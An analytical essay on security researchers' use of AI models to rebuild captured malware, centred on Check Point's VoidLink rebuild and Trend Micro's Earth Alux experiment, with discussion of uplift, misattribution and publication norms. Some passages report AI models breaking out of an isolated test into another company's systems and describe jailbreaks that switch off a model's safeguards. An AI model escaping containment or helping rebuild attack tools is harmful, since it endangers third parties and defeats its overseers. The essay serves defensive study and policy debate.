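# Rebuilding Attackers' Tools with AI: Norms for Security Researchers

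## What it means to rebuild an attacker's tool, and why defenders do it

Malware is software for breaking into, spying on or damaging other people's computers. Security researchers study it using captured material, meaning an attacker's files, source code, planning documents or prompts (written instructions to an AI model) that defenders have obtained. Some of this material comes from victims' machines, and some comes from attackers' mistakes, such as leaving a server with a whole project folder open to the internet. AI coding tools have added a new kind of material, because they store logs of their users' requests on the computer where they run. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed a large collection of such logs that the security group Cisco Talos had gathered from attackers' computers.

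Regeneration means using an AI model to produce a full or partial equivalent of a captured malicious tool. Researchers have long taken such tools apart by hand, and specialists have sometimes rebuilt them that way, but an AI model can now reproduce much of a tool from the captured material. The security company Check Point did this from the leaked plans for a piece of malware called VoidLink, and another company, Intezer, did it from a finished program. The work is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack, because a rebuilt tool behaves the same way whoever runs it.

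### Four separate acts

A researcher can analyse a captured tool, rebuild it in a closed laboratory, use the rebuilt version to test defences, and publish that version or instructions for making it. People debating whether to rebuild attackers' tools can easily confuse these four activities.

Analysis means working out what the tool does, by reading its code or running it in isolation. AI has sped this up without anyone rebuilding the tool. In *Beating XLoader at Speed*, Bukhteyev (2025) used a model to analyze XLoader, an information-stealing program that hides its code under several layers of encryption, and reported that tasks which used to take days took hours. The analysis produced decrypted code and the addresses of the servers that control the malware, which defenders can block.

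Rebuilding an attacker's tool produces a second tool. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports a case from Intezer in which AI agents rebuilt source code for a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder lasting remote access). The backdoor belongs to a family that Cisco Talos attributes to a group called Turla. A standard comparison program scored the copy and the original at 92.8% similar. Intezer's researchers called this figure "a statement about shape" and checked separately, function by function, whether the copy behaved like the original. A rebuild may closely resemble the original and still fail to run, or it may do the same job with quite different code.

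Testing means running something against real defences. The established form is adversary emulation, in which testers imitate a known attacker's behaviour with permission. This need not involve regenerating a tool. For example, *Becoming a Dark Knight* (Self and Esprit, 2023) plans an imitation of the Latin American group Blind Eagle, partly using a remote-access program that the group itself had taken from public sources.

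Publication ranges from threat reports to the release of working tools. A threat report, the mildest form, is a security company's analysis of an attacker's tools and methods. A proof of concept goes further by providing code that shows an attack is possible, though its author did not build it for use in one. A reproduction recipe is any account detailed enough for someone else to repeat a regeneration, even if it contains no code. At the far end, a researcher releases the rebuilt tool itself.

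Security researchers already have a norm for publishing dangerous findings, called coordinated disclosure. They first report a flaw to those who can fix it, then publish after a fix or a deadline. Once the vendor has repaired the flaw, the published details lose most of their value to attackers. The norm fits rebuilt attack tools poorly, because they have no vendor to notify and no patch would make the instructions for building them obsolete.

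One team may do all of this. *Becoming a Dark Knight* (Black Hat, 2023), the abstract for a conference talk by Self and Esprit, describes a group at MITRE, an American non-profit, that studies real attackers, builds malware modelled on theirs, runs it against commercial security products and releases the code. Each step still needs its own justification, because a good reason to run a rebuilt tool in a laboratory does not by itself justify giving it to anyone else.

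### What defenders want from a rebuild

One purpose of rebuilding a tool is to find out how the attacker made it, and in particular whether an AI model wrote it. Most of the evidence for this comes from analysis rather than from the rebuild. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) bases its case for AI authorship mainly on the leaked documents: dated plans in the style of a language model, and source code that followed the written coding rules almost to the letter. The rebuild showed that a model given those documents would produce code resembling the original. This makes it plausible that the attacker's tool was made the same way, but doesn't prove it, because the same code could have been produced some other way.

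Both methods are less useful when defenders have only a finished program. In an interview for *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security named tidy comments on every function as one sign of AI-written scripts. Compiling code into its runnable form removes the comments, as she pointed out, and a rebuild would not restore them.

Detection is the more everyday purpose. Traditional antivirus products look for signatures, fixed patterns from files that someone has already seen, which defenders can write from analysis alone. But signatures have become less useful. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an attacker who used a one-off AI-written script that no signature written beforehand could have matched, and the security company Arctic Wolf found that 39% of the AI-assisted samples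 it analysed had no signature detections when collected. Some tools never put a file on the victim's machine. ARTEX, an AI network-testing system that intruders have adopted, runs on the attacker's own server, so defenders can observe only its behaviour.

To test a rule that detects behaviour, defenders need to run something that produces that behaviour, because reading code is not enough. They often don't need a full rebuild. They can run the captured original in isolation if it is complete, or imitate the few actions that matter. Rebuilding is worth the effort mainly when the captured material is partial or when testers want several versions of the same tool. A team that tunes its alarms to one exact copy learns little about whether they would detect another version. MITRE Engenuity, which runs public evaluations of security products, has its testers perform the same technique in different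 ways because attackers do.

Defenders also want to judge how much skill an attacker needed, since this affects how many others could do the same. Counting the techniques in a captured tool no longer reveals much about the attacker's skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious activity and found that the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average, while the most skilled used about 20. Trying to rebuild the tool is a more direct way to measure the effort needed to make it.

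It is a loose measure, though. Check Point's researchers started from finished plans, so their rebuild tested how hard the coding was, not the knowledge that went into planning. They are also experts, and Biasini found that an attacker's existing skill still largely determined the results. Novices got tools that technically worked but that they could not extend or repair. The most striking fact about VoidLink is that a working version took under a week, against a plan of more than 30 weeks for three teams. That came from the dates on the captured files. Without those dates, a rebuild would have been about the only way to estimate the speed. The case that rebuilding is necessary is probably stronger for this purpose than for any other.

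Analysis is least useful for practising a response, because people cannot rehearse against a document. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, had a model attack a realistic replica of a water treatment plant. They could then adjust the defences and run the same attack again to see whether the changes had helped. The attack had more than 100 steps (PNNL, 2026). The exercise depended on realistic behaviour, which the researchers got by describing attacks in plain language. They did not need to reproduce any particular group's malware.

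### What AI changes

Self and Esprit's slides show how this work was done before AI took over parts of it. Their team chose a group with enough recent reports about it, compared the reports, wrote a step-by-step plan with a source for each step, turned the plan into programming tasks, and then built and debugged the software. Where the reports had gaps, the team looked at the group's other campaigns or at public tools the group was known to favour. Defenders could thus already rebuild attackers' methods from published reports, but turning those reports into software took people with uncommon skills.

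A model can now do much of that translation. PNNL estimated that its AI system reconstructed the attack on the water plant in three hours instead of "multiple weeks". *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reads a threat report, writes a sequence of attack commands for a test network, runs them and repairs those that fail. It took an average of 197 seconds and $0.35 per report. The paper compares this with a MITRE library that had published 14 hand-built scenarios in six years.

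That comparison somewhat overstates the automated system's advantage. The number of published scenarios doesn't show how long they took to make, and MITRE's teams built software, while the automated system produced lists of commands. The system also recovered only about half of what the reports contained. Its best version produced steps that ran 84% of the time for 11 unusually detailed reports from a Korean government agency, and 65% of the time for a second set from elsewhere. Even if a specialist had to spend a day fixing each result, the system would still save a lot of time.

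Threat reports used to inform skilled readers, but AI can now also use them directly to produce a working tool, or most of one. *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, by Flores, Huq and colleagues, describes a test of this at the security company Trend Micro, using one of the company's own reports. The resulting code resembled the original tool as far as the report described it, but an expert still had to finish it. Planning documents make better input than reports because they are written to specify what to build.

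Attackers gain speed in the same way. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, which covers an intrusion at a water utility, describes an attacker who used a model to do days or weeks of tool-building in hours.

A publication's uplift is what it lets such people do that they could not do, or not as fast, with what they already had. The uplift from a recipe should therefore be measured against what an attacker could do with a capable model, the public reports and perhaps the leaked files too. The recipe may save a skilled attacker a few days, or give a novice a tool that half works. Uplift also changes after publication, as models get better at using the same text. PNNL ran its exercise in summer 2025 with a model that is no longer among Anthropic's best, so a report that was hard to turn into code then may be easy to turn into code now.

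### How harm can follow

The most obvious danger is that a rebuilt tool escapes from the laboratory. It could be harder to detect than the original, because it is a new file that existing signatures may miss. A misconfigured network or a careless upload would be enough to release it, and an AI agent working on the tool could also release it through its own actions. Biasini points to an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, during an authorised test with relaxed safeguards, broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's live systems. Those models were not rebuilding captured malware, but a laboratory that lets an agent write and test attack code depends on the same kind of isolation.

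Reuse of published material is harder to undo than an escape, because material is published in order to spread. The developer of ARTEX withdrew its code on October 8, 2026, and an English translation went online the same day. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels on the open internet between June and late November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the withdrawal. The count overstates criminal use because it includes panels twice if their address changes, and because many panels belong to researchers and authorised testers. Still, it suggests that the withdrawal achieved little. The company ThreatBook had the same problem in November when it removed CyberStrikeAI, a similar tool that attackers had adopted, and had to warn users about copies that remained elsewhere.

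Both of those were complete, working tools, and a recipe would probably spread more slowly because each reader has to do some work. Having a tool also doesn't guarantee success with it. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reported that of 405 malware samples with links to AI, only 12 had reached computers in real use. That figure is only partly reassuring, because it covers only samples that defenders had found and recognised as AI-linked. Check Point recognised VoidLink's origin only because its developer had left the plans exposed.

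Rebuilding can also make it harder to tell who made a sample. Investigators often link an attack to a group by the group's habits and code. Flores and colleagues warn that copies made from published reports weaken such links, at least for analysts who match only techniques and technical traces. A researcher can cause this confusion by accident if a laboratory rebuild ends up in one of the shared collections where companies look for new malware. Another company may then mistake it for the original group's latest version and warn its customers about a campaign that does not exist.

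The last kind of harm falls on the model providers. Many of them run safeguard classifiers, AI systems that screen requests to a model and block those they classify as dangerous. A defender who asks for a working copy of an attacker's tool sends much the same request as a criminal who wants one. Such requests are common among criminals. In Anthropic's study, 67% of the banned accounts had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. As these requests become more routine in legitimate research, providers can infer less about a user's intent from the request alone. They must then choose between a strict classifier that blocks defenders and a lenient one that lets through criminals whose requests pass for normal professional work.

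Providers have responded with vetted access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* puts malware analysis and adversary emulation in different tiers, and Anthropic warns that even approved users may have permitted work blocked. These controls don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, depending on the capability. If that is right, a refusal by a leading model delays a determined attacker by a year at most, and a defender whose request a classifier has blocked can use the same open-weight models.

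## Check Point's rebuild of the VoidLink malware

VoidLink is malware for Linux, the operating system most cloud servers run on. It is a framework, a kit of parts that an operator combines for each attack. An implant, a program hidden on the victim's machine, takes orders from the operator's server and can load modules that steal passwords, spread to other machines or erase logs. Check Point Research found the first samples in December 2025 and published *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026) on January 13. The report counted 37 modules. Without mentioning AI, it credited the samples to multiple developers with "a high level of technical expertise" and said the design seemed to point to a commercial product.

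A week later the company changed its account of VoidLink's origins, concluding that one person had probably built it, almost entirely with AI. Check Point Research had obtained source code, planning documents and instructions saved by TRAE, an AI coding tool, because the developer had made several security mistakes, including leaving a server directory open to the internet. The earliest plan, dated November 27, 2025, covered 20 weeks of work, and the documents together covered 30-odd weeks. Yet a test report dated December 4, only a week after the earliest plan, recorded a working program of more than 88,000 lines. If all of that code was new, the developer produced about 12,600 lines a day.

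The researchers then gave the captured documents to a model, using the same coding tool as the developer, and got code that "resembled the actual source code of VoidLink in structure and content". This is the clearest public example of a security company regenerating an attacker's tool from captured plans, though the report gives it only a few paragraphs and The Hacker News (2026) covered it in one sentence.

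### What the captured files had already proved

The value of the rebuild depends on how strong the case was without it. It was already almost certain that AI had drawn up the plans. TRAE automatically saves files that contain parts of its user's requests, and the developer had apparently copied these to the exposed server along with the source code. Check Point Research therefore had the opening instructions, in which the developer asked for a design and a roadmap, though not the whole conversation. Investigators rarely get such direct evidence, and Ansaldo (2026), in *How VoidLink Signals the Dawn of Machine-Built Malware*, calls the exposed evidence "unusually detailed".

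The speed of development is the better evidence that AI also wrote the code, since even a large team would struggle to write 12,600 lines of working code a day in the first week of a project. The close match between the source and the written coding rules is not enough to show this, because a conscientious human programmer would follow the rules too.

Dates on a developer's files can be wrong or forged, but some of the evidence did not depend on them. By December 4, someone had submitted a compiled copy to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The researchers had also watched new samples gain features much faster than scheduled in the plans.

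The claim that VoidLink took a week to build is less well supported. The VirusTotal upload shows that VoidLink existed by early December, but only the captured files show when work on it began. Check Point reported that the developer had probably given the model a small existing codebase to start from, which was then completely rewritten. Cisco Talos, which found a group using VoidLink against technology and financial companies, dated the first victims to September 2025, about two months before the earliest plan. Talos judged that those victims had version 1.0 and that the leaked plans were for version 2.0, so both accounts can be right. But if an earlier version already worked on victims' machines, the week produced a rewrite of a tool that its developer had already been able to test.

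The evidence for a single developer is weaker still. The three teams in the plans were probably the model's invention, which removes a reason to believe in a large group but doesn't show that only one person was involved. Talos wrote that development "seems to be split into teams", without saying whether it had any evidence beyond the plans. In January Check Point hedged the single-developer claim with words like "likely" and "appears". By March, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) had dropped the hedges, though the company cited no new evidence.

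### What the rebuild added

The rebuild showed that the documents were sufficient. It is evidence of AI authorship only to the extent that it would have turned out differently if people had written the original. Bayes' rule makes this precise. To update the odds that AI wrote the code, multiply them by

$$\frac{P(\text{resemblance} \mid \text{AI wrote VoidLink})}{P(\text{resemblance} \mid \text{people wrote VoidLink})}$$

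Both probabilities are high. The documents specified the architecture, the coding conventions and the tests each part had to pass, so a model following them would produce code like VoidLink's whether a person or another model had followed them first. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability is 90% if AI wrote VoidLink and 80% if a person did. Someone who was already 90% sure that AI wrote it should then become about 91% sure.

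The rebuild is stronger evidence that an available model could write malware this advanced, since it would otherwise have failed. In January 2026 it was reasonable to doubt this. As Check Point Research noted, the solid evidence of AI-written malware until then had mostly involved inexperienced attackers or tools that largely copied open-source ones.

Comparing quirks in the original and rebuilt code would have been a stronger test of authorship. *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), by the cloud security company Sysdig, had pointed out that VoidLink's components all carried the same version number. If the rebuilt code had shared such quirks, and no document had specified them, human authorship would have been much less plausible. Check Point reported no such comparison. It did say that the choice of model affects coding style, so a mismatch would have been weak evidence against AI authorship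 unless the researchers had happened to pick the developer's model.

The rebuild may also resemble VoidLink partly because the model worked from descriptions of the finished program. Besides plans, the captured documents included bug reports, test results and progress reports, which someone, probably the model used to build VoidLink, must have written once there was code to report on. Check Point says that it supplied the specifications, but does not say whether it withheld these later documents. It also does not say whether it kept VoidLink's source code from the model, although the heading "Generating VoidLink from Scratch" suggests that it did.

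### What the report leaves out

Check Point's account also omits most of what a reader would need in order to weigh the result or judge the researchers' precautions.

- It gives no measure of similarity. Intezer, in its rebuild of the Turla backdoor, published a score and then checked whether the copy behaved like the original. Check Point did neither. The distinction matters because text and behaviour can come apart: *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026), which ran AI-written malware in isolation and compared it with real samples, found that the generated code often differed from the real code in wording but still did what it was meant to do.
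- It does not name the model. TRAE is an interface to a model, and the report refers only to "the chosen model".
- It does not say how far the rebuild went. One picture shows the source files after the second stage of the plan. The text speaks of implementing each stage, but never says that the researchers finished or that the result could infect a machine. It gives no timings either, and describes the model as working "slowly" in one paragraph and "quickly" in the next. Since VoidLink's speed was the main finding, a timed rebuild would have been worth more than a resemblance.
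- It says nothing about containment. The researchers may have used an isolated network, but a commercial coding tool normally relies on a model on someone else's servers, so the plans and the new code may have passed through another company's systems.
- It does not say whether the researchers deleted, stored or shared the code.
- It does not say whether anyone told the model's provider, or ByteDance, the company behind TRAE. They had two things to hear about: a customer who had used the tool to build malware, and a security company that was doing the same for research. The report mentions no refusal by the model.

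Researchers who want to follow Check Point's example can't learn from its report what precautions to take. This doesn't show that Check Point was careless. The company handles malware every day, so it presumably has isolated machines for it, and it may have contacted ByteDance privately.

### What analysis alone revealed

Other companies studied VoidLink without rebuilding it, and some learned a lot about it. Sysdig published its analysis on January 16, four days before Check Point described the rebuild. Working from the malware, without the leaked plans, Sysdig put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%. Besides the uniform version numbers, it pointed to identically formatted debug messages, replies that filled in every possible field, and the placeholder name "John Doe". It thought that a skilled developer had supplied the design and the security knowledge and had used AI to work faster.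 Check Point therefore went too far when it wrote in its March digest that the AI involvement was "invisible" until the leak.

Another security company, Ontinue, published a second analysis, *VoidLink: Dissecting an AI-Generated C2 Implant*, on February 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code*. Ontinue found that the implant's start-up steps were labelled as phases numbered up to 8, but there was no phase 7 and two different functions were both labelled phase 5. Its researcher took this as a sign that a model had written the parts in response to separate requests and that nobody had reconciled them. He concluded that humans had done little checking.

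Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* gives the most detailed account. Elastic had obtained a separate leak containing the source code of VoidLink's rootkit, the part that hides the malware from the machine's owner. It identified at least four generations of the rootkit and ten successive versions of one component. Some files still contained notes on failed approaches, and comments explained steps too simple for any experienced programmer to bother explaining. But there were also copies compiled for particular versions of Linux, which meant somebody had tested the code on real systems. Elastic concluded that a person had set the requirements and run the tests while a model wrote and repaired the code.

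Elastic attributed this material to the same actor partly because of server addresses. One of those addresses also appears in the samples that Sysdig and Ontinue analyzed, which makes the attribution fairly secure.

A rebuild could not have uncovered this history of trial and error, because rebuilding the malware involves its own trial and error. Researchers might learn from a rebuild what kinds of mistakes a model makes, but not which ones VoidLink's developer ran into.

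Analysis has its own weakness, because experts can read the same sign in opposite ways. Sysdig counted precise Chinese comments and a deep knowledge of the kernel, the core of the operating system, as evidence of human expertise. Elastic read the Chinese comments in its own files as typical of a model's explanations of its own output. It also thought that someone who understood the concepts but could not write kernel code might now get it by working back and forth with a model. Placeholder text is also ambiguous, since Lindsay Kaye said in the interview with Zorz that placeholder names had long turned up in malware because authors copy example code from the internet. Sysdig's 70–80% is thus an expert's estimate with no known error rate. The leaked instructions were much better evidence than any of these signs, and the rebuild added less evidence than either.

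There is also no sign that the rebuild helped defenders detect VoidLink. Check Point's first report had listed digital fingerprints for nine files. Sysdig told customers which of its existing alarms would catch the malware, and Talos listed rules for blocking it on a network. Elastic wrote a signature for the rootkit and recommended comparing several views of the same machine, since a hidden process may be missing from one list but present in another. All of this came from analysis, and the report that describes the rebuild contains no detection advice.

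### What Check Point published and what it kept back

Check Point published a summary of the developer's opening instructions, a list of the document folders, a translated overview of the plan and a few screenshots from the rebuild. It did not release the full documents, VoidLink's source code or the code its own model wrote. Check Point said the detailed documents made the result reproducible, so someone with only the report cannot repeat the rebuild.

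That protection weakens if others have the material. The developer had left the files in an open directory, where others could have copied them, and Elastic separately found VoidLink source code. The report gives anyone who already has the documents much of what else they would need to rebuild the malware.

Elastic and Sysdig never rebuilt anything, but both printed excerpts of the attacker's own code and explained how the rootkit hides, whereas Check Point's rebuild report mostly shows file listings and planning material. Elastic and Sysdig had a reason to publish these details, since knowing how a rootkit hides helps defenders find it. Still, a team's decision not to rebuild a tool is weak evidence of how cautiously it will publish.

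### Whether the rebuild was justified

The best argument for the rebuild is that Check Point had already misjudged VoidLink once and had good reason to check its new claim before publishing it. In its first report, the company took VoidLink for the work of expert developers, and it later said it had initially assumed a coordinated team. Now it was about to tell defenders that one person with a commercial coding tool could produce work of that quality, which would change how they judge an attacker's resources. The plans might not have guided the actual development, or the model might have been unable to carry them out, and trying them was the most direct way to find out.

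Check Point also reported that, in the rebuild, the model could take over almost all the coding, while the developer still had to handle testing, integration and refining the specifications. Researchers could find out whether a commercial model would comply with a request for real malware only by making one, although Check Point does not discuss this in its report.

However, the captured files had already nearly settled the question of authorship, and the rebuild recreated at least part of an advanced tool for spying on servers. That is hard to reconcile with the antivirus industry's rule against creating malware. A smaller experiment might have been enough. VoidLink's plans included ordinary software, such as the operator's web dashboard, and asking a model to build only that would have been a fairly good test of whether the documents worked as instructions. It would not have tested the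 model's safeguards or its ability to write the rootkit, which is the hardest part, but Check Point doesn't say that it needed to know about either.

Check Point's later writing suggests that the rebuild was unnecessary. In its March digest, the company retells the VoidLink story at length without mentioning the rebuild, and its conclusions are, if anything, firmer than before. It also advises defenders to assume by default that AI was involved in making new malware. If they do, proving that AI wrote a particular tool will matter less, and researchers will have less reason to rebuild tools for that purpose.

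The rebuild seems defensible as a check before publication, provided the researchers contained it properly, but it is weak evidence of how VoidLink was made.

Whether to describe the rebuild publicly is a separate question, and there were two reasons to do so. Check Point could hardly rely on an experiment that it kept secret, and the method it described was already known. According to the digest, legitimate developers had been moving to the same plan-first method throughout 2025, so an attacker who read the report would have learned mainly that the method also works for malware. Trend Micro used one of its own reports to test whether even a fuller account would give such a reader much uplift.

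Check Point's choice of which details to publish is harder to defend. It explained why the method works well and which parts of the developer's setup a person could do without. Neither point helps anyone recognise or block VoidLink. It left out the similarity measure, the model's name and the extent of the rebuild. Readers needed those details to judge the finding, and publishing them would have given an imitator little practical help.

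## Trend Micro's test of rebuilding malware from a published report

In 2025, a team at the security company Trend Micro tested whether a model could rebuild malware from a published threat report. Such reports are public, while few people will ever see an attacker's own plans like the ones Check Point's researchers had.

The team got the idea from everyday programming. In *How ‘Vibe-Coded’ Copycat Attacks Could Muddy the Cyber Waters* (Williams, 2025), team member Robert McArdle said they had been using AI to write quick proof-of-concept code and got better results from more detailed specifications. "Then it dawned on us", he said, that the industry's detailed papers about malware were effectively specifications too.

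### From report to code

The team used Trend Micro's own report, *The Espionage Toolkit of Earth Alux*. Earth Alux is a China-linked group that Trend Micro first saw spying on governments and companies in the Asia-Pacific region in 2023 and in Latin America in 2024. Its main tool is a backdoor, which smaller programs install and hide. The report describes all of these programs in detail and includes tables showing how the backdoor arranges its settings and messages. It is still a less complete guide to building the malware than VoidLink's planning documents, because the analysts were describing somebody else's finished program from the outside and had to mark several table entries as unknown.

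Flores and colleagues gave the report to Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus through a coding assistant. The model "readily began generating code" that imitated the backdoor's first stage, the way it communicates and one of the programs that load it. The researchers had the model write the code in one programming language and then in another. They wrote that the code resembled the original "to the point of how much was disclosed", but an expert would still have had to turn it into a working tool.

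It is hard to tell how much more work the code needed. The published account calls technical expertise "essential". In an interview for ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports*, McArdle said that the code needed "a little bit of tweaking to get it to work", which suggests that someone did get it working. Williams wrote only that the copies could have worked after some refinement, and Trend Micro's follow-up describes incomplete fragments. These accounts may all be true, since a small adjustment for a malware analyst could be impossible for a beginner. But they leave unclear whether a beginner could have finished the job, which was the most important thing to find out.

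It is also unclear which model wrote the malware. According to heise's *Vibe malware*, the researchers used models without safeguards, which anyone can download. Flores and colleagues name Claude as the model in the experiment, then add that such unrestricted models made it trivial to avoid a refusal. If Claude wrote everything, the experiment showed that a leading commercial model would imitate a spy group's backdoor in 2025. If an unrestricted model wrote some of it, attackers could have done the same without any provider monitoring them.

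### What a single trial can show

The experiment makes it very plausible that a model can turn a detailed threat report into a useful first draft of the malware, but it shows little about how much the report helped. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to ask the same model for a backdoor without the report and compare the results. They could also have tested McArdle's claim that more detail makes copying easier by trying again with a shortened report. The claim is probably right, since it holds for ordinary software, but an experiment with one report at one level of detail can't confirm it.

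Trend Micro also published no measure of whether the code worked. Its finding is about resemblance, but most attackers have no reason to care whether their backdoor resembles Earth Alux's as long as it runs, stays hidden and follows commands. Resemblance matters mainly to an attacker who wants to be mistaken for Earth Alux, so the experiment may be better evidence about false attribution than about how much reports help criminals build tools. Heise read it in roughly the same way, writing that the method seemed better suited to groups wanting to mislead investigators than to newcomers to crime.

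Trend Micro publishes threat reports partly to attract customers, and the Earth Alux report ends by promoting the company's products. Flores and colleagues concluded that the benefits of detailed reports "significantly outweigh the risks", although their experiment did not measure benefits. They may well be right, but this is their opinion, and their employer publishes such reports. In the team's favour, it chose to publicise a risk in its own company's work when it could have used a competitor's report or kept quiet.

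Some coverage went further than the evidence, including an ITPro headline that described hackers as already turning threat reports into malware. Trend Micro had good evidence for two related claims. Leaked conversations from Conti, a criminal gang, showed its members discussing security companies' posts, and McArdle had seen criminals on forums talk about writing code with AI. Some attackers have probably combined the two by giving a model the posts, but the experiment showed only that they could.

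### Whether to publish less

Flores and colleagues want security companies to keep releasing reports, and to test what a model could do with each one before publication. McArdle himself advises leaving out more detail. He told Williams that authors should ask whether readers need a low-level detail or whether "we want to show off our analysis", and told ITPro that a report need not explain exactly how the attacker implemented everything.

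The rule is easy to apply to details included only to impress readers, but some details in the Earth Alux report are harder to judge. Its tables of message formats would help an investigator interpret messages recovered from a victim, but also help a programmer make a convincing copy of the malware. Trend Micro has not said which parts of the report it would now cut.

Testing a draft requires asking a model for the malware, so every test is a small regeneration with the same risks as any other. Trend Micro didn't propose a pass mark. Its own report gave the model a "significant starting point", yet the company evidently doesn't think it should have withheld the report. A pass would also go out of date as models improve.

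Tim Chase of Orca Security told Williams that he agreed reporting should stay open. He argued that attackers will share techniques with each other anyway, so "if we stop publishing, we just blind the good guys". This argument is strong for tools that already circulate widely, but weaker for a tool that one espionage group keeps to itself, because a report may be the first chance other attackers get to learn how it works. The Earth Alux report covers both kinds. Trend Micro saw other groups using one of the loaders, but mentions no other users of the main backdoor.

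Chase would make an exception for critical infrastructure, where he suggested limiting some details to verified members of government-backed sharing programmes. McArdle said private sharing between companies would create "a second-class tier of defenders", because those who most need the information often have no large security company as a partner. A sensible compromise might be to publish the signs that let anyone detect a tool and share its inner workings on request. Small organisations that investigate a break-in themselves would still be worse off, but most would presumably hire someone for that anyway.

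An attacker who copies a tool from a published threat report is imitating one of the tools that defenders are best prepared for, because they have read the report too. McArdle noted that AI-written copies are hard to spot as files but tend to repeat behaviour that security products have encountered before, so a detection rule written for the original may catch the copy.

### How a copied tool can mislead investigators

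Investigators work out who is behind a break-in by comparing the malware, the servers it contacts and the choice of victims with earlier cases, and they name a group if enough of these match. McArdle said less mature companies often rely on the malware alone, and assume the same people are responsible if a file looks like one they have seen before.

Attackers exploited this habit long before AI. Some used other groups' tools or servers, and North Korean groups have planted Russian-language traces in their programs. Imitating a private tool convincingly was harder, because they needed a copy of it or the skill to write something similar. A model reduces the skill needed, and the threat report supplies the details to imitate. These tend to be the right details, because analysts at other companies will look for the traits Trend Micro published when they try to recognise Earth Alux.

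An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain group carried out a break-in, and then finds that group's backdoor on the victim's machine. If the backdoor is 50 times as likely to be there when the group is guilty as when someone else is, the chance rises to about 85%. If copying has become so common that the backdoor is only five times as likely to be there, the same discovery raises the chance to about 36%, and someone else is still the more likely culprit.

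A company that mistakes a criminal gang for spies may look for stolen documents while the gang prepares to lock its files for ransom. A government that makes a similar mistake may accuse the wrong country.

Flores and colleagues recommend the Diamond Model, a standard method that considers the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims together. "If you can link all four, then you're probably right", McArdle told Williams. The method helps because an imitator can copy a group's tool from a report but does not gain control of the group's servers. But a determined imitator can choose the same kinds of victims, and two intruders may leave traces on one machine. The second problem could grow. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the research organisation RAND in which one AI model built on the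 progress a different model had made in attacking the same target.

The limit Trend Micro found on copying also helps investigators. If a copy matches the original only in what the report disclosed, anyone who has the original can check the rest for differences. A company could leave a few distinguishing traits out of its report, as police hold back details of a crime to recognise false confessions. Other companies would then have to ask it for help before naming a culprit, which would be slower but probably more accurate.

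Trend Micro did not test any of this. It could have given the copy to analysts who did not know its origin and asked them who had made it. Its publications on the experiment describe no real attacks in which an AI-made copy deceived investigators. But a successful deception would be hard to notice, so their absence is only mildly reassuring.

### When a recipe gives uplift

AI researchers mostly use "uplift" for a change in what people can do because they have access to AI, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains. The readers of a recipe already have AI, so the recipe's uplift is

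$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{model and recipe}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{model alone})$$

where success means, for example, producing a working tool within a week. Setting a time limit matters, since a recipe that only saves time would otherwise seem to have no effect.

Better models can raise or lower this number. A weak model cannot follow a threat report, so the report adds nothing. To use invented figures again, a somewhat better model might succeed 50% of the time with the report and 10% without it, and a very strong one 95% with it and 90% without. The very strong model is the most dangerous of the three, but the report adds far less to that danger than it does for the middle one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes a related difficulty in setting limits for AI models, since a capability that seems advanced today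 may be commonplace later.

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic proposed a scoring system for jailbreaks that takes this moving baseline into account. Jailbreaks are unusual ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards. The background was a dispute over the company's Fable 5 model. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the US government imposed export controls on the model in June after Amazon researchers had allegedly got it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's tests then showed that several less capable models could do the same. The two sides could therefore disagree about how much the jailbreak mattered even if they agreed on what the model had done.

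The draft scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and combines scores on four axes. Anthropic designed it for jailbreaks only, so applying it to recipes is an analogy:

| Axis | For a jailbreak | For a recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | What readers can build that the same model would not give them otherwise |
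| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | How many different tools or attacks it helps with |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn it into an attack | How little work is left once a model has followed it |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | How easily an attacker can obtain it |

Assessors score capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall, however easy it is to find or use. Otherwise the four scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The published examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) include a widely shared prompt that switches off a model's caution across many kinds of attack, which scores 4, and an exercise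 of the sort found in common tutorials, which scores 0.

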